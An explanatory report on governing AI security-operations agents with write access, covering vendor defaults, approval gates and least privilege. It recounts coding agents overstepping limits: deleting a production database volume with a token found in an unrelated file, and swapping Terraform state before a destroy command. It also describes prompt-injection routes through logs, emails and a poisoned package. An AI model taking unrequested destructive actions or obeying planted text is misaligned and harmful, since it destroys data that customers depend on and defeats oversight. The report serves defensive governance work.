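# Governing autonomous security operations agents: access controls, approval gates and write-access limits

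## What are security operations agents, and what can they change?

A security operations agent is an artificial intelligence (AI) agent that investigates security alerts and can act through software tools, choosing its own steps. It works in a security operations center (SOC), the team and tools that watch an organization's systems for attacks and respond to them. SOCs first used generative AI for read-only work, such as summarizing alerts and drafting queries. As of late 2026, several large vendors sell agents that can also have write access, meaning permission to change systems rather than only read from them. An agent with write access may edit a firewall rule, disable an employee's account, cut a laptop off the network or install a patch. An organization governing such an agent has to decide what the agent may write to, who or what approves an action, where the rules take effect, and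 how to contain a mistaken change.

Write access increases the damage an agent can do if it makes an error or is hijacked. Attackers can plant text in an email or log file that an agent mistakes for an instruction, a technique called prompt injection. OODA Loop's *Adversaries hijacked AI security tools at 90+ organizations* reports that attackers injected malicious prompts into AI tools at more than 90 organizations in 2025 and stole credentials and cryptocurrency. Those tools could read data but could not rewrite firewall rules. Some SOC agents now on the market can, though nobody had exploited that ability at scale when the brief appeared.

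### From alert to response

Sensors on computers, mail servers, identity systems and networks send events to a SOC, where detection rules flag the suspicious ones as alerts. An analyst then triages each alert by judging whether it is a real attack (a true positive) or harmless activity that matched a rule (a false positive). This usually requires records from several systems. Sasha Slankamenac, an architect at the firm Dariel, told IT-Online that an analyst can spend most of an hour gathering information before making a judgement. The last step, the response, requires write access because someone has to change a system, for example by blocking an address, suspending an account or isolating a machine.

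Agents can gather the evidence and leave the response to a person. Baez gives an example in *MCP and the Agentic SOC*, a post for the software company Splunk. A suspicious login to a privileged account (one with administrator-type rights) sets off an alert. The agent pulls the account's login history, activity on the computer and threat intelligence. It finds that the login came from a source the organization has never seen, that the same computer has produced another suspicious finding, and that the network address has recently appeared in threat reports. The agent presents a conclusion and stops, and an analyst approves the response. Baez expects organizations to drop individual approval for some lower-risk actions over time, but other actions, such as disabling a privileged identity, may always need it.

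The argument for dropping human approval is speed. *Charlotte AI*, the security company CrowdStrike's product page for its agents, reports that the fastest criminal "breakout" of 2025 took 27 seconds. Breakout time is how long an intruder takes to get from the first compromised machine to another. No analyst reads an alert and approves isolating a machine that quickly, although typical breakouts are slower.

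### The agent loop and the playbook

An agent works in a loop toward a goal, such as deciding whether an alert is a real attack. Software around the language model assembles the context from the alert, the agent's instructions and a list of the tools it may use. The model chooses a tool and fills in the inputs, such as a search for every login by one user in the past week, but this only produces a request. The software runs the tool with credentials the organization has issued and adds the result to the context. The model then picks the next step, which may be another tool or a final answer. The loop ends when the model answers or the software reaches a limit on time or steps.

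Google Cloud's *Triage alerts with the Triage Agent* describes a working agent. It first assesses the alert's own details and ends the investigation there if the risk looks low. Otherwise it runs several lookups in parallel: threat intelligence on files, addresses and domains, the dates when the organization first and last saw them, related network traffic, and the tree of processes that led to the suspicious event. It then looks for gaps, draws up a new plan and calls more tools. It ends with a verdict and a confidence level. An investigation takes 60 seconds on average and 20 minutes at most. All of the agent's tools are read-only. Adding a tool that disables a user would give it write access with no other change to the design.

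Security teams have automated responses for years without agents. They use playbooks, which are fixed, reviewed sequences of steps that run the same way each time. The products that run them are called SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response). Google Cloud Security Community's *Accelerating SOAR* describes a playbook as made up of triggers (the events that start it), actions (the operations it performs) and flows (the if-then branches between them). A simple playbook might start when an employee reports an email, look up the sender's domain, and delete the message from every mailbox if the domain is on a blocklist.

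A reviewer can read every branch of that playbook before it goes live, but can't do this for an agent, which chooses its steps only after seeing the evidence. ITWeb, summarizing a SANS Institute paper on network operations that the vendor AlgoSec sponsored, attributes the risk to giving one system discretion over both planning and execution. Fixed logic has its own weakness, which is why teams use agents. Google Cloud's *Agentic Automation* explains that fixed logic can struggle with new situations, missing information and steps that fail partway.

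Vendors now combine agents with playbooks. Google runs an agent as one step in a playbook, and fixed steps then act on its verdict. In Palo Alto Networks' *Get Started with Cortex AgentiX*, agents can also select existing playbooks, scripts and commands as actions. A reviewed playbook selected this way still runs in its reviewed order, but the review did not cover the agent's choice of when to run it and against which machine or account.

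### The main write actions

| Write action | What a wrong change can break | How easily a team can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Adding, editing or deleting a firewall rule | Traffic that an application depends on; or, if the rule is too loose, the barrier against attackers | Easy to restore from a saved configuration, but an intruder who has already come through is still inside |
| Disabling an account or changing its permissions | A person's access to everything, or a service that runs under the account | Easy for one account, hard if the administrators have lost access too |
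| Isolating a machine | The user's work, or every system that relies on an isolated server | Easy to release; the interrupted work may be lost |
| Deleting messages | Legitimate mail, and evidence for the investigation | Easy from a recoverable folder, hard after permanent deletion without a backup |
| Installing a patch | Software that stops working, failed installations, unplanned restarts | Often the hardest: some patches uninstall cleanly, others require restoring the machine |

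Two actions of the same type can differ considerably in scope. Microsoft's suite of security products, Defender, can respond automatically to a suspicious account in two ways. "Contain user" temporarily blocks the account's use on protected computers but leaves the account active. "Disable user" suspends the account. If the organization synchronizes its local user directory with Microsoft's cloud directory, the suspension takes effect in both.

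Account changes can also be harder to undo than they appear. CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026) reports a test by Marcio Enriquez, a student at the SANS Institute, who built a small network with 18 accounts and simulated an attack designed to trigger Defender's automatic response. Defender disabled all 18 accounts, including the local domain administrator, and the domain became inaccessible. The test shows that a series of individually reversible actions can remove the access people need to reverse them. Because it was deliberately provoked on a laboratory network, it doesn't show how often this happens in real organizations. Microsoft did not comment on the research.

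The opposite problem is that an action can be undone by accident. Some organizations run a script that regularly checks that all active employees have working accounts. Microsoft warns that such a script could switch an account back on after Defender has disabled it during an attack.

Patches carry a different risk because they may be faulty even when the decision to install them was sound. *Configuration Behavior*, a manual page from the device-management software maker Ivanti, describes the usual precaution, ring deployment. A patch goes to a group of test devices first and moves on to the rest only if a set percentage of installations succeeds within a set time.

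### Terms for control

An agent's authority is the set of actions it may take, and its autonomy is how far it may take them without human involvement. An agent that may isolate any laptop in the company has wide authority, but it has little autonomy if an analyst must approve each isolation. An agent that may only close false alarms, but does so unattended, has narrow authority and high autonomy. Organizations can set the level of autonomy separately for each action.

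Least privilege means giving an identity only the permissions its task needs, for only as long as it needs them. Palo Alto Networks' *Agentic Assistant security* describes a partial example, in which an agent can use only the actions assigned to it, and only within the permissions of the user who calls it. The example is partial because an agent called by an administrator can use its assigned actions with the administrator's permissions.

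Blast radius is the set of systems and data that one wrong action can harm. Isolating a laptop by mistake may interrupt one person's work for an afternoon, while isolating a domain controller, the server that checks passwords, may block every login in the company.

A guardrail is any control meant to stop or limit harmful agent actions, such as a cap of ten isolations an hour. It is "built-in" if the agent's vendor ships it as part of the product. An approval gate, another common guardrail, holds an action until a person or an independent check allows it.

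An enforcement point is the place where a rule is applied to an action. It may be the agent's own platform, a gateway (a separate service that checks the agent's tool calls and holds the credentials), the network, or the target system. Vendors disagree over whether the platform or the network is better. In IT-Online, Slankamenac gives the example of a team that writes into the agent's prompt that it must not disable a privileged account without approval. The agent will probably comply, but if the rule matters, the agent should not have that permission without a built-in approval step. The workflow or the user directory is then the enforcement point, and the rule holds even when the model doesn't follow its prompt.

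### What vendors ship in late 2026

Nearly every vendor advertises human control, but in several products it is a setting the customer can change, and the defaults differ widely.

Microsoft has the most permissive default among the large SOC vendors. Its automatic attack disruption contains devices, disables or contains users and, in a preview feature, isolates devices, all without asking for approval first. It uses several kinds of machine-learning model, including small language models, and chooses from a short list of responses after matching signals to an attack, so it is a borderline case of an agent. Microsoft's language-model assistant is a separate product. *Security Copilot in Defender* (cristinadagamah, 2026) presents it as help with detecting, triaging and investigating threats.

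Microsoft's attack disruption has no obvious approval gate. Microsoft recommends the "Full" automation level for groups of devices, but the "Semi" level also lets disruption act without manual approval. A customer who wants neither can set a group to "no automated response" or exclude particular users, devices and addresses, though Microsoft advises against doing so widely. The company claims at least 99% confidence for containment actions, meaning the precision of its detectors on production data. Even if this is accurate, up to one detection in a hundred could be wrong, and the figure doesn't measure how much damage a wrong one would do.

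CrowdStrike's prebuilt agents produce information, summaries and recommendations, and the company states that Charlotte AI takes no automated response actions by default. An authorized member of the security team must configure any action that affects the organization's systems, and can set it to run automatically or wait for approval. CrowdStrike (2026) announced in September that customers set the level of autonomy for each workflow, up to fully autonomous execution. The available actions depend largely on which tools the customer authorizes. The company advertises more than 98% accuracy, but this measures how often the agent's triage decisions match those of CrowdStrike's own analysts, not how well it responds to threats. Its figure of a 90% cut in response time comes from a customer's own assessment.

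Customers must opt in to Google's triage agent, which has no write tools. Changes happen later in the playbook, where a true-positive verdict can lead to a step such as "Isolate Host" or "Block User". Teams can choose whether to pause the playbook before that step. Google Cloud's *Triage and respond to cases* describes a playbook that waits at a yes-no question while an analyst reads the agent's findings. The sample logic in Google Cloud's instructions requires high confidence before a false-positive verdict closes an alert automatically, but sets no confidence threshold for remediation after a true-positive verdict. A customer who copies this logic will require less confidence to isolate a machine than to dismiss an alert.

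Google Cloud's *Agentic defense with Google Security Operations* claims that the agent cuts a typical 30-minute analysis to 60 seconds. By default, though, the agent waits five minutes after an alert before it starts, so that late events can arrive. TechInformed's *Google's SOC agent cuts alert review from 30 minutes to 60 seconds* notes that Google's account leaves out some metrics and describes the containment features as a preview.

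Palo Alto Networks makes the firmest promise on approval. The company says sensitive actions need a user's explicit consent and never run automatically. The range of possible actions is wide, since it includes whatever commands and playbooks the customer has connected. But the customer can mark which actions count as sensitive, so the promise would not cover an unmarked action that changes a production system. On its product page, *AI is making adversaries 100x faster*, the company invites customers to define when agents act independently and when they need approval.

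Cisco's AgenticOps for security concentrates on firewalls and network access. Cisco's *AgenticOps for security management* lists four agents:

- a policy agent that turns a plain-language request into draft firewall rules
- a VPN agent that diagnoses faults in the encrypted links between sites
- a zero trust agent that looks for people and devices with overly broad access
- a performance agent that detects traffic patterns likely to slow applications down

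By default, these agents prepare an action and an administrator approves it. In Cisco's *Security needs a new operating model*, the system drafts candidate rules, ties them to the business requirement, explains its reasoning and then validates the change before deployment. Pulse 2.0's *Cisco Expands AgenticOps Innovations Across Networking, Security, And Observability* mentions proposed actions that an administrator can execute with a single click. Cisco's wording varies on whether approval is compulsory. In a post about the wider platform, Cisco calls every agentic action reversible and subject to human approval, but its technical page *Limitations and considerations* says only that some workflows "may require" manual validation or administrative approval. It is therefore unclear whether a customer can let an agent deploy a firewall rule unattended.

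Alibaba Cloud's Security Operations Agent recommends firewall protection rules, with a comparison of old and new rules and a risk analysis. Customers can have the recommendations applied automatically every hour.

Ivanti's products often appear in the same discussions, but they do patching and IT service work, not SOC response. Continuous Compliance finds devices that missed a scheduled maintenance window and patches them outside the schedule. *Ivanti Neurons AI automates IT operations, reducing manual work and security risk* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes this as "eliminating manual intervention". It is a Windows-only task that the customer switches on or off. Once it is on, customers control it mostly through filters set in advance, which select patches by severity, risk score or approved group. By default, it deploys only critical security patches. This is closer to scheduled automation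 than to an agent that chooses its own steps.

The Neurons self-service agent fits the definition of an agent better. It resolves employees' IT requests through conversation and has built-in guardrails for policy, approvals and data context. It was in controlled release in April 2026. In Ivanti's *Unified Agentic AI Framework*, actions run through the platform's workflows, which include the approval gates, so which actions need a person's approval presumably depends on how each customer has built those workflows.

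## How have agents with write access caused damage?

Most documented losses come from coding and infrastructure agents, which write software and manage the cloud systems it runs on. Like security operations agents, they use tools with an organization's credentials. Several people affected have published detailed accounts, which show how an agent comes to make a wrong change but not how often a security agent would make one.

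Damage from agents with write access has three main causes. An agent can make a mistake on its own, such as blocking a suspicious network address that belongs to the company's payment provider. An attacker can steer the agent through text it reads, which is called prompt injection. The agent's credentials can also allow more than its task requires, so that an agent meant to isolate laptops can isolate servers too. OWASP, a software-security nonprofit, lists similar risks in its risk categories.

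Broad credentials rarely start an incident, but they allow a mistake or a planted instruction to do more damage. Narrowing them limits the damage from both, although the agent can still isolate the wrong laptop. Switching to a more capable model may reduce mistakes, but it leaves the credentials just as broad.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On April 24, 2026 (the date in the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* listing), a coding agent deleted the company's live production database, which its customers depended on. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

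Both sides have published accounts. The founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, blames Cursor and the hosting company, Railway. Railway's side comes from Mahmoud Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. They agree on the main sequence:

1. The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a test copy of the system, when it hit a credential mismatch. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume (a virtual disk) at Railway, although nobody had asked for a deletion. The missing control was a rule, enforced outside the model, that would stop the agent at an unexpected obstacle and hand the problem to a person.
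2. The agent needed an API token, a string of characters that works as a password for software. It went looking and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Nothing separated the agent's workspace from stored credentials.
3. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it gave access to everything in the account, including the power to delete volumes. Least privilege was missing.
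4. The agent sent Railway a single request to delete the volume, which held production data. Railway's API, the interface through which other software gives it commands, did not ask for confirmation or check whether a staging task should be touching production. An approval gate at Railway would have held the request.
5. The deletion took effect immediately. Someone deleting the same volume from Railway's dashboard would have had 48 hours to undo it, but the API had no such delay.
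6. The volume's backups went too, as far as PocketOS could tell. The newest copy that Crane could restore was three months old. PocketOS lacked a recent backup that it could reach and that the deletion could not touch.

The deletion took nine seconds. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars and the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane restored the old backup and spent the day helping the companies rebuild three months of reservations from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. There was also no tested recovery procedure with a published time limit.

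Railway recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduces Crane's April 27 message announcing the recovery and describes the restoration as apparently complete. Some summaries of the case are therefore out of date. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an incident entry with an AI-generated summary, lists a 30-hour outage and significant data loss. But the 30 hours was how long Crane had waited for an answer, and by then his customers were already working from the old backup.

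The two accounts differ on how far Railway tokens could be limited. Crane writes that they can't be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replies that Railway already offered tokens limited to one workspace, or to one project and environment, but concedes that the setup process didn't make the right choice obvious. A token limited to staging would have prevented this deletion. However, PocketOS wanted the token to manage its domains. If those were production domains, a token limited to production might still have been able to delete the production volume. Abdelwahab mentions finer permissions only for outside apps that act on a user's behalf.

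They also differ about the backups. Crane quotes a warning in Railway's documentation that wiping a volume deletes all of its backups. Abdelwahab says Railway also keeps off-site copies for disasters, and that the deletion made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard. PocketOS therefore had a recoverable copy but couldn't see or use it for days. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to its API and now also delays deleting backups.

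Crane's title refers to the text that the agent produced when he asked why it had deleted the volume. According to that text, the agent had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked, and had broken its safety rules. A language model generates such an explanation in response to the question, so it is weak evidence of what led to the action. It does suggest that the agent's instructions included safety rules. But the rule it quoted forbids destructive commands in git, a tool that tracks versions of code, so it didn't literally cover deleting a cloud disk. Whether or not the rule applied, Crane and Slankamenac are right that enforcement has to happen outside the prompt. Crane would put it in the systems that receive the agent's requests.

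### The same command can be right or wrong

The effect of a command depends on the state of the system when it runs. Deleting a volume, for example, is routine if the volume holds test data. *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, by Alexey Grigorev (writing as alexeyondata), gives a clearer example, in which a person watched the agent and thought the command was correct.

On February 26, 2026, Grigorev, who runs an online course platform, was using Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to move a different website to Amazon's cloud, AWS. The agent used Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure from a written description. Terraform lists everything it manages in a "state file". Grigorev had changed computers and left this file on the old one, so Terraform had no record of the existing infrastructure and started building everything again.

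Grigorev noticed, stopped the process and told the agent to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied his old Terraform files to the new computer and pointed the agent to them for comparison. The agent unpacked them and replaced the current state file with the old one, which Grigorev didn't notice. It then proposed using Terraform's "destroy" command, saying that Terraform should remove what Terraform had created. That seemed logical to Grigorev, and he let the command run.

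The command would have removed the duplicates if it had used the newer state file, but it used the old one and removed the course platform's database, network and servers. The database held two and a half years of homework and projects, and its automatic snapshots disappeared too. AWS support found a snapshot that Grigorev couldn't see in his account and restored it about 24 hours after the deletion.

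Fortune (2026) traces the deletion to a small setup mistake on a new laptop. That mistake explains the duplicates, but the production system would not have been lost if the agent had not also swapped the state files. The command could affect both websites because Grigorev had earlier put them under one Terraform setup to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, although the agent had advised keeping them apart.

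Grigorev needed to see the list of resources that Terraform was about to delete. Reading the command before approving it would not have helped, because its wording was the same in both cases. He calls it an "auto-approve" command in his timeline, referring to an option that skips Terraform's usual request for confirmation. A security operations agent could run into the same problem with an approved instruction to isolate every machine in a group called "infected" if a domain controller were in the group by mistake.

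### Amazon's dispute over Kiro

In December 2025, a disruption hit AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending on Amazon's cloud. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarizes a Financial Times report that attributed a 13-hour outage to Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. According to that report, engineers had let Kiro make changes by itself, with an operator's permissions and without requiring a colleague to review them.

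Amazon rejected this account in a public reply. It called the disruption brief and blamed user error in the form of a misconfigured role (a named set of permissions). It said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. The disruption affected only one service in one of Amazon's 39 regions, and no customers contacted the company about it. Amazon also told Reuters that it was a coincidence that AI tools were involved and that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with them, as The Decoder reports.

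The newspaper also described a second outage. Amazon first said that this incident had not affected a customer-facing AWS service, and later called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". According to GeekWire, Amazon acknowledges one limited disruption, which it attributes to access settings rather than a flaw in the tool.

Amazon's reply confirms one of the three causes, since a misconfigured role means someone or something had permissions it should not have had. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have done the same damage. But its reply doesn't explain why the tool deleted and recreated a live system, if the Financial Times is correct that it did. An error by the agent and an overly broad role could both have contributed. Amazon's remedies included mandatory peer review for production access, which would help with both.

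Coverage of these cases often includes an earlier one from July 2025. *AI Agent Guardrails That Work*, by danilchenko, reports secondhand that an agent from the coding company Replit destroyed a founder's database during a code freeze.

None of these accounts mentions an attacker. In the PocketOS and Terraform cases, the agent made an unsafe assumption or change while trying to complete a legitimate task, and its credentials gave it access to production systems.

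### Why monitoring can miss a harmful action

Monitoring systems typically record which identity made a request, what the request did and whether the credentials were valid. The PocketOS deletion looked normal by those measures. Abdelwahab explains that Railway's API treated the request exactly as it would treat one from an automated deployment script. The request was wrong because the agent was supposed to be working in staging and had taken the token from an unrelated file, but Railway's API had no way to detect either fact.

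A security operations agent would be even harder to monitor. Its job is to disable accounts and isolate machines, so a harmful action may look like routine work. A log can show that the agent used valid credentials to disable a finance director's account at 2 a.m., but the entry will look the same whether an intruder had stolen the account or the agent had mistaken a business trip for an intrusion.

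Human intruders increasingly use real credentials and ordinary administrative tools, so defenders have to look for malicious intent in actions that seem legitimate. CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026) found that 82% of the company's detections in 2025 involved no malware, and that abuse of valid accounts made up 35% of cloud incidents. These figures describe intrusions in general, not hijacked agents, but an attacker who gained control of an agent would have the same cover without having to steal a password.

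Monitoring can still help if it compares an action with what an identity normally does. A good detection rule could have flagged the disk deletion because the token had only ever been used to change web domains. But the deletion took nine seconds and had no delay, so the warning would have come too late to stop it.

Analysts may also have too many warnings to check. In CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report*, detection leads triggered by AI agents grew 2.5 times as fast as leads triggered by people. Leads are activity to investigate, not confirmed attacks, so part of the growth may come from harmless agents behaving unusually. Reconstructing an incident can also be slow. ITWeb's *The trillion-dollar AI bet needs a security strategy* reports that outside researchers spent six days on site trying to work out how OpenAI's security-testing agents had reached another company's systems in 2026.

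### How prompt injection reaches an operations agent

Security operations agents are unusually exposed to prompt injection because attackers write much of the text these agents read. In an investigation, this attacker-written text may include the body of a phishing email, the name of a suspicious file or the contents of a request to a web server.

An attacker without an account on the network can still plant an instruction in something that a security product will record in an alert or log. When the agent looks up that record as evidence during its normal work, the planted text enters the same context as the agent's real instructions. The model can't reliably tell the two apart, so it may request whatever action the planted text calls for.

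Infosecurity Magazine's *"Ghostjacking" Exploits AI Agents' Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* describes an attack demonstrated by the security firm Tenet. When Cloudflare's firewall blocks a malicious request, it logs the request. An agent that later reads the log may treat text in the request as an instruction, so the attacker can reach the agent even when the firewall works as intended. Tenet says this can lead to a takeover of the targeted company's whole domain.

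This case comes from research rather than a known loss. Tenet points out that 42% of Fortune 500 companies run Cloudflare and 48% run Datadog, a monitoring service. Fewer companies are at risk, because a company must also have an agent that reads these records and has enough write access to do damage.

CrowdStrike describes a similar reported attempt against a security tool, in which a phishing email contained hidden text meant to confuse an AI system that sorts suspicious mail. The goal was to get the email past the system, not to make it change anything. CrowdStrike adds that such techniques have not yet worked consistently at scale. An attacker targeting an agent with write access could try to prevent a needed response or trigger a harmful one, such as disabling the accounts of the people investigating the attack.

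A tampered tool can also do harm even when the agent chooses the right action and has suitable permissions. In the third quarter of 2025, attackers published a fake connector for Postmark, an email service. The connector copied the legitimate software that lets agents use Postmark, but it also forwarded users' emails to an address the attackers controlled.

### What CrowdStrike counted at 90 organizations

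The figure of more than 90 organizations with hijacked AI tools comes from the same CrowdStrike report. The full report describes something narrower than CrowdStrike's announcement, which attributed the thefts to injected malicious prompts and so sounds like it describes 90 separate cases of prompt injection.

In August 2025 an unidentified attacker uploaded malicious versions of Nx, a set of tools for building software, to npm, a public library from which developers download code. When developers installed them, the attacker's program ran on their computers and looked for installed AI assistants, such as the command-line versions of Claude and Gemini. It used the assistants to generate commands for stealing login details and cryptocurrency. According to Trend Micro, the malware ordered the assistants to scan the victim's entire file system.

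CrowdStrike says it responded to more than 90 customers whose systems were running this malicious code, all from one campaign. It doesn't say how many of them had an AI assistant that followed the prompts, or how many lost anything. The count covers only CrowdStrike's customers, so the total number of organizations affected could be much higher.

The campaign also differs from the kind of prompt injection that threatens a security operations agent, in which the agent comes across hidden text while doing its normal work. This attack began with a poisoned software package, and the attacker's code was already running on the victim's computer when it directly instructed the AI tools to help with the theft.

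The OODA Loop brief blurs this further by calling the hijacked products "AI security tools" in its headline, when the ones CrowdStrike names are general assistants that developers use for coding. "Read-only" is a poor description of these products, even if, as the brief says, none of them could rewrite a firewall rule. Coding assistants can usually edit files and run commands, as Claude Code did when it deleted Grigorev's database. In the Nx campaign, the attackers mainly wanted to find and copy secrets, which required reading.

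The figure is good evidence that attackers will use whatever AI tools they find on a compromised machine, but it is little help in estimating how often planted text can take over an agent that investigates alerts.

### Have security operations agents caused losses?

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a security operations agent causing a serious loss through a wrong write action, although unpublished cases may exist. Discussions of the subject treat it as a future risk. In PCQuest's *Agentic AI in cybersecurity*, Aaron Bugal of the security company Sophos discusses what organizations should do when an agent makes a wrong decision, but he gives no real example. The closest to a documented mistake is the SANS student's laboratory test of Microsoft Defender, in which the student deliberately provoked a borderline case of an agent.

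One likely reason is that few such agents have had much opportunity to cause damage. A survey by Dropzone AI, which sells AI for security operations, found that 39% of respondents use AI in full production in their SOCs, according to ITPro's *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC*. But Dropzone's Brett Candon says many teams still use chatbot-style tools that wait for an analyst's questions. Several of the main vendors also disable write actions or require approval for them by default.

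Companies also have little reason to publish such mistakes. Grigorev and Crane wrote about their own small businesses, and Crane wanted to pressure two suppliers. A bank whose security agent locked out a department for an hour would probably record an access problem and fix it privately. The public record therefore overrepresents dramatic deletions at small companies relative to short outages at large ones.

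The coding incidents apply only partly to security operations agents. The PocketOS agent could search a developer's files and send any request to an outside service. A security agent with a short list of fixed tools and no access to stored tokens could not have done the same, so the coding incidents may overstate the danger in this respect. They probably understate the danger from prompt injection, because a coding agent mostly reads its owner's files, while a security agent spends its time on material that attackers wrote. A security agent is also more likely to cut off people and systems that a company needs, or to open a path through the firewall that nobody notices, than to wipe a database.

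## How can an agent's write access be limited?

An organization normally limits what employees and scripts can change by assigning each a role. The quickest way to deploy an agent is to give it one of these existing roles. But a role defines only which permissions its holder has, not when to use them. Employees use judgement to decide when, and scripts follow fixed code, but an agent acts on its interpretation of the task, which may be wrong.

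### Why existing roles fit agents badly

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) compares how an employee, conventional software and an agent would process invoices. All three can pay an approved invoice, but they respond differently when a document-signing subscription needed for the work is about to lapse. The employee recognizes the renewal as a new commitment and refers it to someone else. Conventional software stops because its rules don't cover renewals. The agent may pay because it infers that renewing helps with the task. Even if the vendor and amount are within its limits, nobody authorized it to enter a contract.

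Giving an agent an analyst's role causes similar trouble. A company may let its analysts disable any account, trusting them not to fall for a phishing email asking them to disable the finance director's. A script may hold equally broad permissions, but reviewers can read exactly which commands it will run. An agent provides neither assurance. *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (Malik, Jayasinghe and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent can respond differently to identical inputs and is open to prompt injection.

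Designing a new role for the agent is also difficult, because nobody knows in advance which permissions a task will need. Zhou and Zhang (2026) explain in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that different plans for the same goal can require different permissions. To stop an intruder who is using a stolen account, for example, an agent could end the account's sessions, reset its password, suspend it or isolate the laptop. A role that covers all four gives the agent more authority than any one plan needs, but if the role covers only one, the agent cannot stop the intruder when that method fails.

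The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked industry in a concept paper how to apply least privilege when an agent's actions are hard to predict. The paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), lists security agents as a possible use case. It drew more than 600 responses, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. In October, NIST published ten principles in a post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), and acknowledged that current technology doesn't fully meet all of them. The project is meant to produce a practice guide, but its official page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still lists it as soliciting comments.

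### Separate identities and short-lived credentials

Many people give an agent their own password or key. NIST's *Back to the Future* warns that this creates gaps in accountability. If an agent deletes a firewall rule through an analyst's account, the deletion appears in the log under the analyst's name. NIST wants each agent to have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the user or system that operates it.

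Separate identities also keep one agent's permissions from spreading to others. In Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building agents, all unpublished agents in a project share an identity, so a permission that one agent needs goes to all of them. Microsoft advises customers to treat this shared identity as having a broader blast radius. Publishing an agent creates a separate identity for it, and an administrator has to assign the agent's permissions again to that new identity.

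Credentials should be hard to reuse. The PocketOS agent could immediately use the token it found because the hosting company accepted that token from anyone. NIST notes that such tokens and keys are often left unprotected in configuration files and logs. In September, NIST (2026) published final guidelines on protecting tokens.

OpenAI describes an alternative in which the agent gets a new, narrow credential for each piece of work:

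1. A person or system starts a task. The platform creates a task token that records who started it, which agent is doing it and what it may involve.
2. When the agent needs a tool, the software around it exchanges the task token for a credential that works briefly, for one resource and action.
3. The target system checks the credential and decides whether to allow the action.

Foundry carries out a similar exchange, so developers never handle the tokens. Each token names the one service that should accept it, so a token for file storage can't open the user directory. OpenAI also recommends keeping credentials out of the agent's context. The PocketOS agent copied a token into a different request, which an agent can't do if it never sees the token.

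A short lifetime mainly protects against forgotten and stolen credentials. It does little to prevent mistakes the agent makes while the credential is valid. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, so a token that expired after ten minutes wouldn't have prevented it. Expiry can also give a false sense of control during an incident. Responders need to both stop the task and revoke the credential because, as OpenAI points out, stopping a task may leave tokens valid at other services, and revoking a credential doesn't stop work already underway.

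Just-in-time access applies the same idea to permissions by giving an identity write access for a particular job and removing it afterwards. NIST says this is not yet common practice everywhere. The length of the grant also has to suit the user. Eight hours is reasonable for an engineer changing a few settings, but an agent could make thousands of changes in that time, so for an agent a cap on the number of changes matters more than a time limit.

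### Delegated authority

An agent with its own identity still needs a reason to act. Under delegated authority, it acts on behalf of a particular person, and its access depends on what that person may do. Malik and colleagues calculate effective access as an intersection:

effective access = the user's permissions ∩ the agent's role ∩ what the current context allows

The symbol ∩ means that an action must appear in every set. Suppose an analyst may isolate laptops and servers and disable accounts. The agent's role lets it isolate laptops and servers, but not disable accounts. If the current incident involves three laptops, the agent may isolate those three laptops and do nothing else. If a trainee who isn't allowed to isolate machines starts the same agent, the agent can't isolate any either.

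Palo Alto Networks' agents already combine the first two sets. Adding the third would limit an agent called by an administrator to the systems involved in the incident.

Every action an agent takes has to be checked. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) proposes testing each action against the agent's identity and its current authority. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) explains that a valid credential is not enough because it shows which agent made a request, but not whether anyone with the right authority wanted that specific action. The risk is a "confused deputy", an intermediary that uses its own authority for someone who lacks it. For example, an agent with permission to disable accounts might disable one because a trainee asked.

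The intersection blocks the trainee's request, but it is weaker against prompt injection. Surapani and colleagues treat an injected instruction as another confused deputy, because the agent acts on untrusted text with the authority of the person who started the task. If a senior analyst asks an agent to investigate a phishing email, and hidden text in the email leads it to request an isolation, the user and the agent's role are the same as for a genuine request, so only the context can limit the damage. It would stop the agent from isolating a server outside the incident, but not from isolating the wrong laptop within it.

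### Microsoft's five permission layers

The most detailed published example comes from Malik and colleagues at Microsoft, who describe how the company controls more than 20 agents in its network operations. The agents investigate faults in the equipment that connects Microsoft's data centers. They don't do security operations, but like security agents, they work on live infrastructure and read incident descriptions that could contain planted instructions.

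Each request carries the delegating person's token, the agent's own identity and context such as the incident that triggered the work. The system first checks that the person's token is still fresh and the agent's identity is valid. It then applies five layers of rules, from the whole platform down to the circumstances of the request. Any layer can reject the request, and the system denies anything that the rules don't specifically permit. Kubernetes, which manages software across groups of servers, can apply similar admission rules to requested changes.

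This example applies the paper's sample rules to an invented request. An agent investigating a fault requests the status of network ports on six devices. It calls the function "Topology-GetInterfaceStatus" in the TopologyService tool and gives "dc2-east" as the data center.

| Layer | Rule | This request | A request that would fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | The caller must belong to an approved security group | The caller is in the group | The caller is in no approved group |
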